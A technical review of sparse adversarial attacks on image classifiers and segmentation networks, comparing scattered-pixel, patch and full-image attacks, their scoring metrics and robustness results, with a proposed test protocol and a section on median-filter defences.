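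Sparse-RS did better than attacks with access to the gradient. By altering up to 50 pixels, about 0.1% of an ImageNet image, it made the two classifiers mislabel 98.2% and 95.8% of the images, compared with 87.0% and 81.2% for PGD0. CornerSearch, an earlier attack by Croce and Hein, reached 82% and 72% on a smaller sample. It tests every pixel on its own with eight extreme colours, then combines changes at random, favouring those that did best individually. This took up to 600,000 queries per image, 60 times the limit for Sparse-RS. CornerSearch's lower success rate despite the extra queries fits the idea that pixel changes have to work well in combination, so testing them individually gives limited information.

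Whether random search or sPGD is stronger depends on the network and the number of steps. Zhong and Liu found that with fewer than about 1,000 steps, sPGD was well ahead on most networks, especially on larger images, where there are more positions to search. With 10,000 steps, the random search Sparse-RS did better on some networks trained to resist attacks. One of these networks still classified at least 81.7% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under either version of sPGD but only 61.8% under Sparse-RS, so testing it with sPGD alone would have overstated its accuracy under attack by about 20 points.

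### Removing needless changes

PointWise and SparseEvo work in the opposite direction. They start from an image that already fools the network and undo changes for as long as the attack still succeeds, so they need only the network's labels. Schott and colleagues introduced PointWise in 2019 in their work on classifying handwritten digits. It restores original pixels greedily. SparseEvo, introduced by Vo and colleagues in 2022, keeps a list of ones and zeros that marks the altered pixels, much like a perturbation mask, and improves it with an evolutionary algorithm.

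An attack on a classifier succeeds if the classifier outputs the wrong label. Segmentation labels every pixel, so Song and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the share of changed labels stayed above a threshold. A higher threshold preserves more of the damage but lets the attack remove fewer pixels from the perturbation. They tried several thresholds and reported the run that came closest to altering 5% of the pixels.

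The size of segmentation images is a serious obstacle to testing pixels one at a time. An attack that restored one pixel per query would need more than 500,000 queries to test every pixel of a 1024 by 512 image once.

### SegPAR

SegPAR extends RFPAR, an earlier attack on classifiers and object detectors, which uses reinforcement learning to choose pixels from the whole image. Song and colleagues found that on segmentation, RFPAR spends most of its queries on a few regions where labels change easily and neglects the other classes. SegPAR instead searches each class region separately:

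1. It submits the clean image and divides the resulting label map into one region per predicted class. These regions stay fixed.
2. For each class, it cuts out the smallest rectangle that contains the region and passes this crop to an agent, the part of the program that learns where to attack.
3. The agent scores every position in the crop. SegPAR turns the scores into probabilities, with zero for positions outside the class region, and draws pixels without repeats.
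4. The agent also gives a probability for each colour channel of these pixels. A weighted coin toss then sets the channel to 0 or 255, so each altered pixel gets one of eight colours.
5. SegPAR submits the altered image, computes a reward for each class from the new labels, and adjusts the agent to make successful choices more likely.
6. When the reward stops improving, SegPAR keeps the best image, resets the agent and starts altering more pixels in that image. It repeats this for up to 100 rounds.

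Step 3 matters because class regions are often irregular. The rectangle around a thin pole may contain mostly building and sky. Without the mask, the agent would alter many pixels outside the pole and receive rewards for damage to other classes.

SegPAR also divides the pixel budget by class. RFPAR can alter any 5% of the image's pixels, whereas SegPAR targets 5% of each class region. When an image has few classes, SegPAR adjusts this share to keep the total near 5%.

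### Why rewarding every label change misleads the search

RFPAR's standard reward counts the labels that differ between the current image and the next candidate. This makes sense in the first round, when every changed label is a new error. In later rounds, some labels are already wrong, and changing them may correct them.

Song and colleagues therefore compare each label with the network's prediction on the clean image. Their discrepancy reward is the number of labels that differ from this prediction after the change, minus the number that differed before. Both rewards are also divided by the number of altered pixels and a constant, which doesn't affect the comparison below.

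Take ten pixels that the network labelled as road on the clean image. After a few rounds, it labels four of them as pavement and the other six still as road. The attack now has two candidates for the next image:

| What happens to the label | Standard reward per pixel | Discrepancy reward per pixel | Pixels in candidate A | Pixels in candidate B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays wrong: pavement → pavement | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
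| Reverts: pavement → road | +1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Becomes wrong: road → pavement | +1 | +1 | 2 | 1 |
| Changes to another wrong class: pavement → car | +1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Stays as it was: road → road | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 |

The first four rows are Song and colleagues' four cases, and the last row completes the count. Candidate A leaves six labels changed and candidate B leaves three. But the standard reward is 2 for A and 4 for B, so the search would choose B and end up with fewer changed labels than before. The discrepancy reward is +2 for A and −1 for B.

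Under the standard reward, an attack could earn points indefinitely by switching one label back and forth. Under the discrepancy reward, the gains and losses from such switching cancel. Ignoring scaling, the sum of this reward over all accepted changes equals the number of labels that differ from the clean prediction at the end, the quantity the attacker wants to maximise.

Song and colleagues also tried the discrepancy reward in other attacks. It helped a lot on Pascal VOC, where Sparse-RS, adapted to use only labels, lowered DeepLabV3's mIoU to 25.8% with the discrepancy reward and 42.3% with the standard one, while altering the same share of pixels. On Cityscapes, the difference was small, with mIoU at 15.2% for the discrepancy reward and 17.2% for the standard one. RFPAR did less damage on Cityscapes with the discrepancy reward, leaving PSPNet at 17.1% instead of 15.3%.

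Song and colleagues suggest that the agent gets too little feedback to learn from on a large image, because there are so many possible changes that it rarely finds one that adds new wrong labels. RFPAR also altered fewer pixels with the new reward, 3.9% instead of 4.6%, which may explain part of the difference.

### Results on four networks

Song and colleagues' main test used 100 random validation images from each of three datasets: Cityscapes, Pascal VOC and ADE20K, which has varied scenes and 150 classes. They attacked two convolutional networks, DeepLabV3 and PSPNet, and two transformers, SegFormer and SETR. Each attack could submit up to 1,000 images to the network for each original and aimed to alter about 5% of the pixels. The next table gives the mIoU on Cityscapes, with the share of altered pixels in brackets.

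| Network | No attack | PointWise | SparseEvo | RFPAR | SegPAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3 | 79.8% | 43.3% (5.72%) | 22.8% (5.43%) | 17.6% (4.51%) | 10.1% (3.33%) |
| PSPNet | 79.3% | 39.1% (5.78%) | 24.6% (4.50%) | 15.3% (4.61%) | 5.7% (3.53%) |
| SegFormer | 80.2% | 59.4% (10.51%) | 60.2% (5.30%) | 56.6% (4.51%) | 34.1% (3.96%) |
| SETR | 78.0% | 60.7% (9.14%) | 60.2% (5.71%) | 52.7% (4.53%) | 48.1% (3.89%) |

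SegPAR did the most damage on every network and altered the fewest pixels. It also came first on the other two datasets. On Pascal VOC, it lowered DeepLabV3's score from 86.1% to 23.8% by altering 2.24% of the pixels, using an average of 680 queries.

These scores don't show how many labels were wrong. The attack is designed to change as many labels as possible, but Song and colleagues' tables report only mIoU. With 19 classes, the mIoU would be 5.7% if the road kept an IoU of 80% and the other 18 classes averaged 1.6%. In that case, a large part of each street scene would still be labeled correctly.

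A separate budget for each class also suits a score that counts every class equally. When both attacks used the standard reward on DeepLabV3, SegPAR damaged most classes much faster than RFPAR, and the IoU for traffic signs, traffic lights, people and riders fell sharply within about 200 queries. These objects usually cover few pixels, and Halmosi and colleagues found in their full-image attacks that small objects are often easier to attack than large ones.

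The transformers held up better. SegFormer kept 43% of its original score and SETR 62%, compared with 7% for PSPNet and 13% for DeepLabV3. Song and colleagues attribute this to the transformers' ability to use information from the whole image. In Nakka and Salzmann's experiments, however, wide context made networks more vulnerable to changes far away. But they concentrated their changes in certain areas and didn't test a network that uses attention throughout.

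The gap may also result more from the search than from the networks. When an attacker sees only labels, 1,000 queries may be enough to find damaging changes against PSPNet but not against SETR. An attacker who can compute gradients might do much better against the transformers.

### Comparison with white-box attacks

Song and colleagues compared SegPAR with PGD0 and both versions of sPGD on two networks. According to their chart, SegPAR often did more damage than PGD0 and came close to sPGD when few pixels could change. This is striking for an attack that uses only labels, but three features of the test put the white-box attacks at a disadvantage.

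The white-box attacks had few steps. Song and colleagues gave each attack a total of 1,000, counting one SegPAR query as equal to one gradient update. The white-box attacks had to divide their updates among five pixel budgets, which left each attack only 200 for the largest budget, while SegPAR could use all 1,000 queries to reach it. PGD0 used its 200 updates for 20 restarts of ten steps each. In their tests on small CIFAR-10 images, Zhong and Liu gave PGD0 300 steps per attack and sPGD 10,000.

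They also used plain cross-entropy, which gets much of its gradient from pixels that are already wrong. SegPAR's discrepancy reward avoids this problem because making a wrong label more certain doesn't increase the reward. Switching sPGD to the confidence-masked loss would remove most of the problem there too, and would change only one line of code.

Neither PGD0 nor sPGD was designed for segmentation, and Song and colleagues conclude that the task needs stronger white-box sparse attacks of its own. An attacker with full access to the model could therefore do at least as much damage as SegPAR's scores show, using the same number of pixels.

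### Networks trained to resist attacks

Song and colleagues also attacked networks trained on adversarial images with standard adversarial training (SAT) or DDCAT. *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (2026) describes DDCAT as a method that treats pixels differently during training depending on their boundary properties. The table shows the mIoU before and after SegPAR, with the share of altered pixels in brackets.

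| Network | Cityscapes | Pascal VOC |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3, ordinary training | 79.8% → 10.1% (3.33%) | 86.1% → 23.8% (2.24%) |
| DeepLabV3, SAT | 69.3% → 39.4% (4.25%) | 77.5% → 32.6% (2.92%) |
| DeepLabV3, DDCAT | 71.0% → 42.8% (4.24%) | 82.8% → 29.7% (2.73%) |
| PSPNet, ordinary training | 79.3% → 5.7% (3.53%) | 86.0% → 24.0% (2.29%) |
| PSPNet, SAT | 67.7% → 38.4% (4.47%) | 89.1% → 33.2% (2.79%) |
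| PSPNet, DDCAT | 71.4% → 40.5% (4.22%) | 83.5% → 38.2% (2.55%) |

On Cityscapes, the trained networks kept more than half of their original score. On Pascal VOC, they kept between 36% and 46%, compared with 28% for the ordinary networks. Song and colleagues suspect that image size partly explains the difference, because a larger image gives a sparse attack more positions to search. If so, some of the protection on Cityscapes comes from the limit of 1,000 queries and would shrink against an attacker with more queries or access to gradients.

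The networks may also differ in ways other than the defence. PSPNet with SAT scored higher than ordinary PSPNet on clean Pascal VOC images, although adversarial training usually lowers accuracy somewhat. The differences on that dataset are small enough that other training details could matter.

### How much of the damage comes from the positions?

SegPAR, sPGD and Sparse-RS all choose positions and colours together, and Song and colleagues' main results include no attack on fixed random positions. Those results therefore can't show how much of PSPNet's fall from 79.3% to 5.7% an attacker could have achieved with a random mask.

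Results on classifiers suggest that good positions aren't always necessary. When Sparse-RS could alter 150 pixels of an ImageNet image, about 0.3%, it fooled one network on every image, with a median of 25 queries. The attack starts from random positions with random extreme colours, so for half of the images it succeeded after little searching.

The other result comes from a test in which the attacker couldn't choose which pixels to change. Croce and colleagues ran PGD on a frame two pixels wide around the edge of the image, with any colours allowed. The frame has 1,776 pixels, or 3.5% of the image (the paper gives 1,176, which doesn't match the frame's dimensions). The attack fooled both classifiers on every image. With a frame three pixels wide, it made them output a class of the attacker's choice every time. The edge isn't the best place to attack, since most photographs show their subject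 nearer the centre. But a classifier has only one label to change, and a frame is a connected shape rather than scattered pixels.

Choosing positions had a clearer benefit in *Out-of-the-box* (Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler, 2025), which attacked object detectors by first identifying small sets of pixels that are enough to cause a detection. Targeting these pixels gave smaller and less visible attacks than other gradient-free methods.

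For segmentation, the best clue is how well Sparse-RS did with so few queries. With the discrepancy reward, it lowered PSPNet's mIoU on Cityscapes to 13.9% by altering 4.87% of the pixels. Croce and colleagues worked out how long their search takes in a linear model if it swaps one pixel per query. To find k pixels that all belong to the best m out of N, it needs on average

(N − k) · k · Σᵢ 1 / ((k − i)(m − i)) queries, with i running from 0 to k − 1

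For a 1024 by 512 image, finding 5% of the pixels that all belong to the best 10% would take about five million queries. Larger swaps help at the start, but after 1,000 queries the positions are probably still far from the best ones. Much of the damage may therefore come from extreme colours on pixels that are not much better than random ones. Some of it may not need a search, because setting 5% of the pixels to random extreme colours is already severe noise. Song and colleagues don't report the effect of that noise alone.

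SegPAR's advantage over RFPAR fits this explanation too. SegPAR gives each class region the same share of altered pixels, which avoids crowding them into a few areas. A uniform random draw does this automatically, so random masks may already have part of this advantage.

A tester can measure the value of positions by separating the two choices. *Explaining 3D Point Cloud Semantic Segmentation Models Through Adversarial Attacks*, a 2025 paper on attacks on 3D point clouds, does something similar when it selects critical points and sets the gradient to zero everywhere else. For images, the tester would first run sPGD with the confidence-masked loss and save its mask. The next step is to discard the colours and run masked I-FGSM from the clean image on four kinds of mask, all with the same k, ε and number of steps:

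- the mask from sPGD;
- the k pixels with the highest G;
- random pixels, with as many in each class region as in the sPGD mask;
- pixels drawn uniformly from the whole image.

The difference in APSR between the sPGD mask and the uniform masks shows how much choosing positions helps. If the random masks with matched class counts do as well as the sPGD mask, only the number of pixels per region matters, not their exact positions. The mask with the highest G could even do worse than a uniform draw, because the largest gradients may cluster in a few places and leave the rest of the label map untouched.

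The search for the sPGD mask takes most of the time. On BiSeNet, each I-FGSM step took about 0.02 seconds on Maag and Fischer's hardware. If an sPGD step takes about as long, 200 steps take four seconds per image, but 10,000 steps take more than three minutes, or about 28 hours for the 500 Cityscapes validation images. It makes sense to start with a small sample of images. If the sPGD mask is barely more effective than the uniform masks on that sample, the time is better spent on more optimisation steps and more random draws.

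## Comparing scattered pixels with a patch and with the full image

If a random-subset attack makes a network mislabel 60% of an image, a tester still needs to know what a patch or a full-image attack would do to the same network. Testers can seldom learn this from published figures, because the studies use different scores and place different limits on the attacker.

### What the scores count

Suppose a street scene is 70% road, 20% car and 10% person, and the network labels every pixel correctly. One attack makes the network label all the car and person pixels as road. Another makes it label half the road pixels as car.

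| Attack | Pixels wrong | IoU road | IoU car | IoU person | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars and people become road | 30% | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Half the road becomes car | 35% | 0.50 | 0.36 | 1 | 0.62 |

The second attack is slightly more damaging by APSR, but the first is much more damaging by mIoU, and only the first hides people from an automated car.

The gap can be even wider on Pascal VOC, where Halmosi and colleagues found that 74% of the validation pixels are background. If an attack made a previously perfect network label every pixel as background, APSR would be 26%, but mIoU would fall to 3.5% (0.74/21). They therefore also scored the foreground alone. Under attack, one PSPNet trained only on adversarial images still labelled 39% of all pixels correctly, but only 8% of the foreground pixels.

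APSR includes the network's errors on the clean image, while some studies count only changed labels. If the network mislabels a share e of the clean image's pixels, the two figures differ by at most e. With e = 5%, an attack that changes 40% of the labels has an APSR between 35% and 45%. The difference matters little for a strong attack, but it can change the result of a close comparison.

In *On the Feasibility and Generality of Patch-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Kontár and Horváth (2022) put a patch of 2 by 2 pixels on the headlight of a parked car, which changed 7,461 labels. That is about 1,865 labels per altered pixel, but only 1.4% of the labels in a 1024 by 512 image, or 0.4% in a full-size Cityscapes image. A random-subset attack at p = 5% can change at most 20 labels per altered pixel, even if it changes every label in the image. This ratio is therefore useless for comparing attacks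 that alter different numbers of pixels.

The mIoU also depends on whether testers pool the pixels of all images or compute the IoU for each image and then average. Suppose one image shows a large bird of 9,000 pixels, another shows a small bird of 1,000 pixels, and an attack erases only the small one. Pooling gives an IoU of 90% for birds, while averaging over the two images gives 50%.

Most studies compute mIoU from pixel counts pooled over all images, rather than averaging the scores of individual images. Halmosi and colleagues computed both for a network trained to resist attacks. Under attack, its pooled mIoU fell from 72.1% to 32.8%, while its average over images fell from 74.1% to 13.2%. The predicted label maps suggest that the network still segmented large objects but missed small ones. An attack on scattered pixels could therefore erase small objects from the predictions for most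 images and still look weak by pooled mIoU.

An attacker can also target a specific score. In their work on segmentation (not Sparse-RS), Croce and colleagues note that a class's IoU can't exceed the share of its pixels that the network labels correctly, so the mIoU can't exceed the average of these shares over the classes. To lower that average, they divide each pixel's loss by the number of pixels of its class in the training set, which gives errors on rare classes more weight. On a resistant network at ε = 12, this attack left 36.9% of the pixels correct and an mIoU of 6.7%. Without the class weights, it left fewer pixels correct (31.5%) but a higher mIoU (10.3%). The choice of loss therefore depends on which score the tester wants to lower.

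### A patch that has to work on many images

Nesti and colleagues designed their patch for an attacker who puts up a poster by the road and can't know which images a passing camera will record. They look for a single pattern δ that does well on average:

δ* = argmax_δ E[L(f(x̃), y)]

Here x̃ is the image with the patch pasted in, and E is the average over images and random transformations. The transformations shrink or enlarge the patch by up to 20%, shift it from the centre of the image by up to half its own width and height, and add noise to its colours. Nesti and colleagues trained each pattern for 200 passes over 250 Cityscapes images and tested it on the 500 validation images.

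The loss excludes the pixels under the patch, so the attack concentrates on the rest of the image. As the section on running the attack described, the loss balances the gradients from correctly and wrongly classified pixels. Two extra terms keep the patch smooth and favour printable colours.

For comparison, Nesti and colleagues also trained patches without transformations, always placing them in the centre of the image. The table lists the mIoU with random colours, then with a patch trained on transformations, then with a patch trained for the fixed position.

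| Network | Clean | 300 × 150 pixels | 400 × 200 pixels | 600 × 300 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet | 78% | 70 / 58 / 54% | 67 / 50 / 45% | 60 / 38 / 28% |
| BiSeNet | 69% | 63 / 45 / 39% | 61 / 29 / 21% | 54 / 19 / 5% |
| DDRNet | 78% | 73 / 65 / 55% | 71 / 59 / 42% | 65 / 45 / 9% |
| PSPNet | 79% | 76 / 42 / 33% | 73 / 23 / 0% | 67 / 1 / 0% |

A patch on 8.6% of the image can destroy the label maps of three of these four networks if the attacker knows its position in advance. The random colours show how much of the loss comes from covering part of the scene.

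The patches did much less damage in CARLA, a driving simulator. Nesti and colleagues put them on simulated billboards of 7.5 by 3.75 metres at three locations and tested three of the networks after retraining them on simulator images. In all nine combinations of network and location, the patch trained for a fixed position left the mIoU within 2 points of the result for a random pattern. Patches trained with transformations lowered the mIoU by 1 to 10 points more than a random pattern did. A third kind of patch, for which the attacker knows the exact positions of the billboard and camera, lowered it by 2 to 13 points more.

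To test a patch outdoors, Nesti and colleagues drove through their city with a dashboard camera, trained a patch for ICNet on the images, and printed it as a 1 by 2 metre poster. In the example they show, the poster changed the labels over a sizeable area around it, but not in distant parts of the image. The effect weakened as the camera moved away. They conclude that such attacks may have little practical relevance for automated driving, although expense and traffic kept this test small.

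Kontár and Horváth also printed a patch, which made a network label a real cylinder as a cube. The scenes contained only simple objects, and the published evidence is one example photograph. During training, they averaged neighbouring patch pixels over 3 by 3 windows, which gave better results. Such averaging removes most of a pattern made of isolated pixels. A camera blurs neighbouring points in a similar way, so a printed pattern of single scattered pixels would be unlikely to survive being photographed.

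### How many labels can an attacker dictate?

Kontár and Horváth also argue that no small patch can produce every possible label map. A network built from common components divides its inputs into regions, and within each region its raw scores are linear functions of the input. They calculate an upper limit on the number of regions and assume each region yields at most one label map. By this count, a 2 by 2 patch on a U-Net could fully control at most 13 by 13 labels.

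The assumption is doubtful because the class with the highest score can change within a region. A linear classifier, for example, has only one region but can output several classes. Counting the patch's possible colourings gives a safer limit. A 2 by 2 patch has 12 colour values with 256 levels each, so it can take about 10²⁹ different forms. With 19 classes, 23 pixels have more possible combinations of labels than that, so the patch can't fully control the labels of more than 22 pixels.

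The same count gives a limit of about 5.6 labels per altered pixel for any patch with free colours, or 28% of the label map at p = 5%. For scattered pixels with ε = 32, each colour value has at most 65 levels, which lowers the limit to about 21% of the label map. The limit does not depend on the shape of the altered area.

An attacker who only wants wrong labels is less constrained than one who wants a particular label map. Each pixel has 18 possible wrong labels, so an enormous number of label maps are wrong at every pixel, and the attacker needs to produce only one of them.

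### What differs in Maag and Fischer's comparison

Maag and Fischer gave the patch attack and the random-subset attack the same number of pixels, but they call the two methods difficult to compare, and the table shows why. The patch column is based on Nesti and colleagues' description.

| | Patch attack | Random-subset attack | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | Any valid colour | Within ε of the original | Patch |
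| Scene behind the altered pixels | Covered by the patch | Mostly still visible | Patch |
| Images | One pattern for all images | New changes for each test image, using its true labels | Random subset |
| Position and size | Vary during training | Fixed | Random subset |
| Loss | Two balanced gradients, plus terms for smoothness and printing | Confidence-masked loss | Probably random subset |
| Optimiser | Adam, 200 passes through the training images | 20 or 36 sign steps on the test image | Unclear |

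The results of Nesti and colleagues allow an estimate of one of these differences. Training for varying positions and sizes weakened the patch's attack by 6, 8 and 14 points of mIoU on BiSeNet, from the smallest size to the largest, and by 10, 17 and 36 points on DDRNet. Maag and Fischer's patch was also trained with transformations, so it was probably weakened more on DDRNet than on BiSeNet. That may help explain why the random-subset attack needed only ε = 16 to outperform it on DDRNet but ε = 32 on BiSeNet. The random-subset attack would probably need a larger ε on both networks to outperform a patch trained for a fixed position.

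Maag and Fischer refer only to default parameters for the patch size. Nesti and colleagues used 400 by 200 pixels to test their loss and 300 by 150 in the simulator, but their article doesn't call any size the default. Anyone repeating the comparison should take the size from the settings in their public code and report the resulting p.

The choice of score also matters, because the patch mostly damaged the upper part of the image, while the random subset mostly damaged the lower part, which is largely road. Errors on the road add a lot to APSR but may lower mIoU only slightly, as in the example with half the road. Maag and Fischer report only APSR for this comparison, while Nesti and colleagues report mIoU and the average accuracy per class. The random subset might have beaten the patch on APSR but not on mIoU.

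Maag and Fischer suggest combining the two attacks because each damages different regions. A tester could keep the total budget the same by using half the pixels for a patch and scattering the other half.

### What full-image attacks can do

Full-image attacks show how much damage is possible when the attacker can alter every pixel. Rony and colleagues' ALMA prox is a good reference for ordinary networks. It searches for the smallest change that makes 99% of the labels wrong.

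This attack is a poor reference for networks trained to resist attacks. Halmosi and colleagues ran it on DeepLabV3 and Cityscapes and scaled its changes down wherever they exceeded ε = 8. On the ordinary network, the mIoU averaged over images fell from 51.2% to 1.9%. On a version trained only on adversarial images, it fell from 32.7% to 30.5%, whereas their full set of ten attacks lowered it to 21.8%. The attack probably needs changes far larger than 8 levels to get 99% of the labels wrong on such a network, and those changes may have little effect once scaled down.

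SEA, a set of three attacks by Croce and colleagues, is designed to do as much damage as possible at a fixed ε. Each attack runs for 300 steps, and SEA keeps the most damaging result for each image. One attack uses the class weights described above. Another ignores every pixel that already has a wrong label, even if the network has low confidence in that label. The third replaces cross-entropy with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

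If q is the probability of the true class, lowering its raw score raises this loss at a rate of

½ · q(1 − q) · log((1 + q)/q)

The rate goes to zero for pixels that are confidently right or confidently wrong. For the three pixels from the earlier comparison of losses, A (right), B (narrowly wrong) and C (confidently wrong), the shares of the total pull are 15%, 67% and 18%, compared with 6%, 34% and 60% under plain cross-entropy. Pixel A gets the same share as under the confidence-masked loss, and the tester doesn't have to choose a threshold.

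SEA also lowers ε in stages during the run. It spends the first 30% of the steps at twice the permitted ε and the next 30% at one and a half times. It then brings the colours back within the permitted ε for the remaining steps. For the same total number of steps, this nearly always did more damage than a constant ε or several restarts.

The table compares SEA with SegPGD and CosPGD, which also ran for 300 steps. CosPGD weights each pixel by how closely the prediction matches the true label. The figures are the share of Pascal VOC pixels that the network still labels correctly. Both networks have the same architecture, but Croce and colleagues trained the second on adversarial images, starting from an image classifier that already resisted attacks.

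| Network | ε | CosPGD | SegPGD | SEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (93.4% on clean images) | 0.25 | 76.6% | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| | 0.5 | 46.9% | 43.0% | 31.1% |
| | 1 | 17.2% | 12.9% | 4.9% |
| Resistant (92.7% on clean images) | 4 | 89.0% | 88.7% | 88.6% |
| | 8 | 77.8% | 74.2% | 71.7% |
| | 12 | 56.6% | 45.3% | 28.1% |

The attacks differ little while the network resists them and much more once it starts to fail. At ε = 12, the resistant network keeps twice as many correct labels under CosPGD as under SEA, so testing with CosPGD alone would overstate its robustness. Random-subset attacks often cause this kind of partial damage, so a weak optimiser could easily distort their results.

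These figures also show why the missing patch size matters. By the linear rule for budgets, ε = 16 on a random subset corresponds to a full-image ε of 0.34 if p is 2.1%, and of 1.4 if p is 8.6%. On the ordinary network in the table, SEA would leave between 31% and 70% of the pixels correct at ε = 0.34, and fewer than 5% at 1.4. In Maag and Fischer's test on BiSeNet, the random subset at ε = 16 did less damage than the patch. That would be unsurprising if p were 2.1%, but if it were 8.6%, the result would suggest that the linear rule overestimates the effect of scattered changes, or that 20 steps were too few. This is only a rough check, because the networks and datasets differ.

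Halmosi and colleagues give the clearest example of a test too weak to reveal a network's vulnerability. One of their ten attacks, DAG, lowered the image-wise mIoU of an ordinary DeepLabV3 from 51.2% to 1.0%. A version trained only on adversarial images scored 33.4% without an attack and 33.5% under DAG, so it looked completely resistant. But the strongest single attack lowered its score to 17.2%, and taking the worst result across all ten attacks for each image gave 15.9%.

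The best attack also depended on the network. Lowering the similarity between the raw scores and the true labels worked best on the ordinary DeepLabV3, reducing its mIoU to 0.0%. The same attack left the resistant version at 22.6%, more than 5 points higher than the best attack on that version did.

*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025) extended full-image tests to 76 trained segmentation networks, including recent transformers. The networks' accuracy on clean images varied a lot, but CosPGD with ε = 8 and 20 steps lowered almost all of them to an mIoU near zero, so the test couldn't rank them. The benchmark has no tests with patches or random subsets of pixels.

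Mask2Former seemed slightly harder to attack than the other networks, but the benchmark could run only plain PGD on it because the code doesn't provide a separate loss for each pixel. Its apparent strength came from the short attack. With 40 steps instead of 20, its mIoU fell to 0.35% even with ε lowered to 2, below the 3.8% of a small SegFormer. The confidence-masked loss also needs a loss for each pixel, so a tester would have to adapt the code before running a random-subset attack on Mask2Former.

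The benchmark also measures how well networks segment images with 15 kinds of ordinary damage. One kind, impulse noise, sets scattered colour values to black or white. This is close to the unoptimised-noise control that Maag and Fischer's experiment lacks, and the benchmark's software reports a separate score for each kind of damage.

### Budget, reach and visibility

| | Random subset | Patch | Full image |
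|---|---|---|---|
| Altered pixels | A few per cent, scattered | Usually 1 to 9%, in one region | All |
| Change to each colour value | 16 to 32 levels in Maag and Fischer's test | Any valid colour | Often up to 8 levels |
| Distance to the labels at p = 5% | About 2 pixels on average | About 200 pixels on average | None |
| Damage to ordinary networks | Higher APSR than a patch at ε = 16 or 32 | BiSeNet's mIoU from 69% to 5%, with a fixed position | Over 99% of labels wrong |
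| Visibility | Specks, clearest on smooth surfaces | Obvious, but may pass for a poster | Hard to see at ε = 8 |
| Access the attacker needs | The image data or the sensor | A surface in the scene | The image data |
| Tests in the real world | No optimised attack | Printed posters, with a local effect | Not practical for a whole street scene |

At p = 5% and ε = 32, scattered changes have a root-mean-square size of about 7.2 levels over the whole image, compared with 8 levels for a full-image attack at ε = 8. The two would therefore get similar scores on an image-quality measure based on squared differences, but they would look different to a person. Halmosi and colleagues describe full-image changes at ε = 8 as invisible in their examples, whereas a single pixel that is 32 levels too bright can stand out against the sky.

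Of the three attacks, only the patch is a plausible threat from someone without access to the camera or its data. An attacker who can edit the image data has little reason to alter only random pixels, because a full-image attack does more damage and is harder to see.

### A like-for-like test

To find out whether scattering itself makes an attack stronger, a tester should change the shape of the altered area and keep everything else the same:

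1. Choose the number of altered pixels. On a 1024 by 512 image, 26,244 pixels are 5% of the total and form a square with sides of 162.
2. Divide the same number of pixels into blocks of different sizes and place them at random without overlap, as in the table below.
3. Draw ten masks for each block size. The single large block should also get ten random positions, because a patch in the centre isn't a random draw.
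4. Give every mask the same colour limit. Run the test once with ε = 32 and once with any valid colour.
5. Optimise the colours for each test image separately, with the same loss and number of steps for every shape. The schedule from SEA works for any mask. With 300 steps and ε = 32, the attack runs 90 steps at 64, 90 at 48 and 120 at 32.
6. Run each mask again with random colours under the same limit.
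7. Attack the full image with ε = 1.6, which matches 5% of the pixels at ε = 32 under the linear rule, and again with ε = 8.

| Side of each block | Number of blocks |
|---|---|
| 162 pixels | 1 |
| 54 pixels | 9 |
| 18 pixels | 81 |
| 6 pixels | 729 |
| 2 pixels | 6,561 |
| 1 pixel | 26,244 |

If altered pixels mainly affect the labels near them, APSR should rise steadily as the blocks get smaller, because more of the image will be near an altered pixel. The rise should be steepest in a network like the FCN, which Nakka and Salzmann could hardly affect from 50 pixels away. In PSANet, where a patch in the centre already changed most labels, APSR may hardly depend on block size.

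The results should include APSR before and after the attack, the share of changed labels, and mIoU both pooled and averaged over images. APSR for the unaltered pixels alone is also necessary because, when the attack can set pixels to any colour, a large block hides the part of the scene behind it, whereas the neighbours of a single altered pixel still show what it belongs to.

To find the worst case over ten masks, a tester can take the highest APSR for each image. The worst-case pooled mIoU is harder to find, because replacing one image's result changes the totals for the whole dataset. Croce and colleagues solved the same problem when combining several attacks. They started with the attack that gave the lowest pooled mIoU, then went through the images in random order and switched an image to another attack whenever that lowered the score. Five to ten rounds were usually enough, and the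 method works just as well for choosing among masks.

In a second version of the test, closer to the poster scenario of Nesti and colleagues, the tester trains one pattern per mask on 250 training images and applies it unchanged to the validation images. Metzen and colleagues showed that a single pattern can work on unseen images when it covers every pixel. If a scattered pattern fails where a block of the same size succeeds, the advantage that Maag and Fischer measured may come from computing new changes for each image.

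Each step takes about 0.02 seconds on BiSeNet, so 300 steps take about six seconds. Running six block sizes with ten masks each takes about six minutes per image, or about five hours for 50 images at one colour limit.

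## Checking defences against scattered changes

A defence that stops one kind of attack may do nothing against another, and few researchers have tested a segmentation defence on scattered pixels. A tester would normally start with the defences that need the least computation. Filters need no training and detectors need little, whereas adversarial training means retraining the whole network, and a formal guarantee can take thousands of runs per image.

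### Filtering the input

A 3 by 3 median filter replaces each colour value with the middle one of the nine values in the window around it. On a piece of road, for example, these values might run from 100 to 108, with 104 in the centre. If an attacker raises the central value to 136, the middle value becomes 105, so the filter reduces a change of 32 levels to a change of 1. Raising it to 255 has the same result, because the median doesn't depend on how far the highest value is above the others.

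If the attacker alters at most four of the nine pixels, the output stays within the range of the unaltered values, but with five or more the attacker can choose the output. For pixels drawn at random, the binomial distribution gives the share of windows in each case. The last column is for an image of 1024 by 512 pixels.

| p | Windows with at least one altered pixel | Windows with five or more | Number of windows with five or more |
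|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.6% | about 0% | 0.006 |
| 5% | 37% | 0.003% | 17 |
| 10% | 61% | 0.09% | 467 |
| 20% | 87% | 2.0% | 10,266 |

At p = 5%, the attacker therefore controls only about 17 of the 524,288 output pixels.

A patch of the same area is 162 pixels wide, and 97.5% of the windows centred on it contain only altered pixels, so the filter can only output the attacker's colours there. It removes very fine texture, but vertical stripes two pixels wide pass through unchanged because at least six pixels in every window match the one at its centre.

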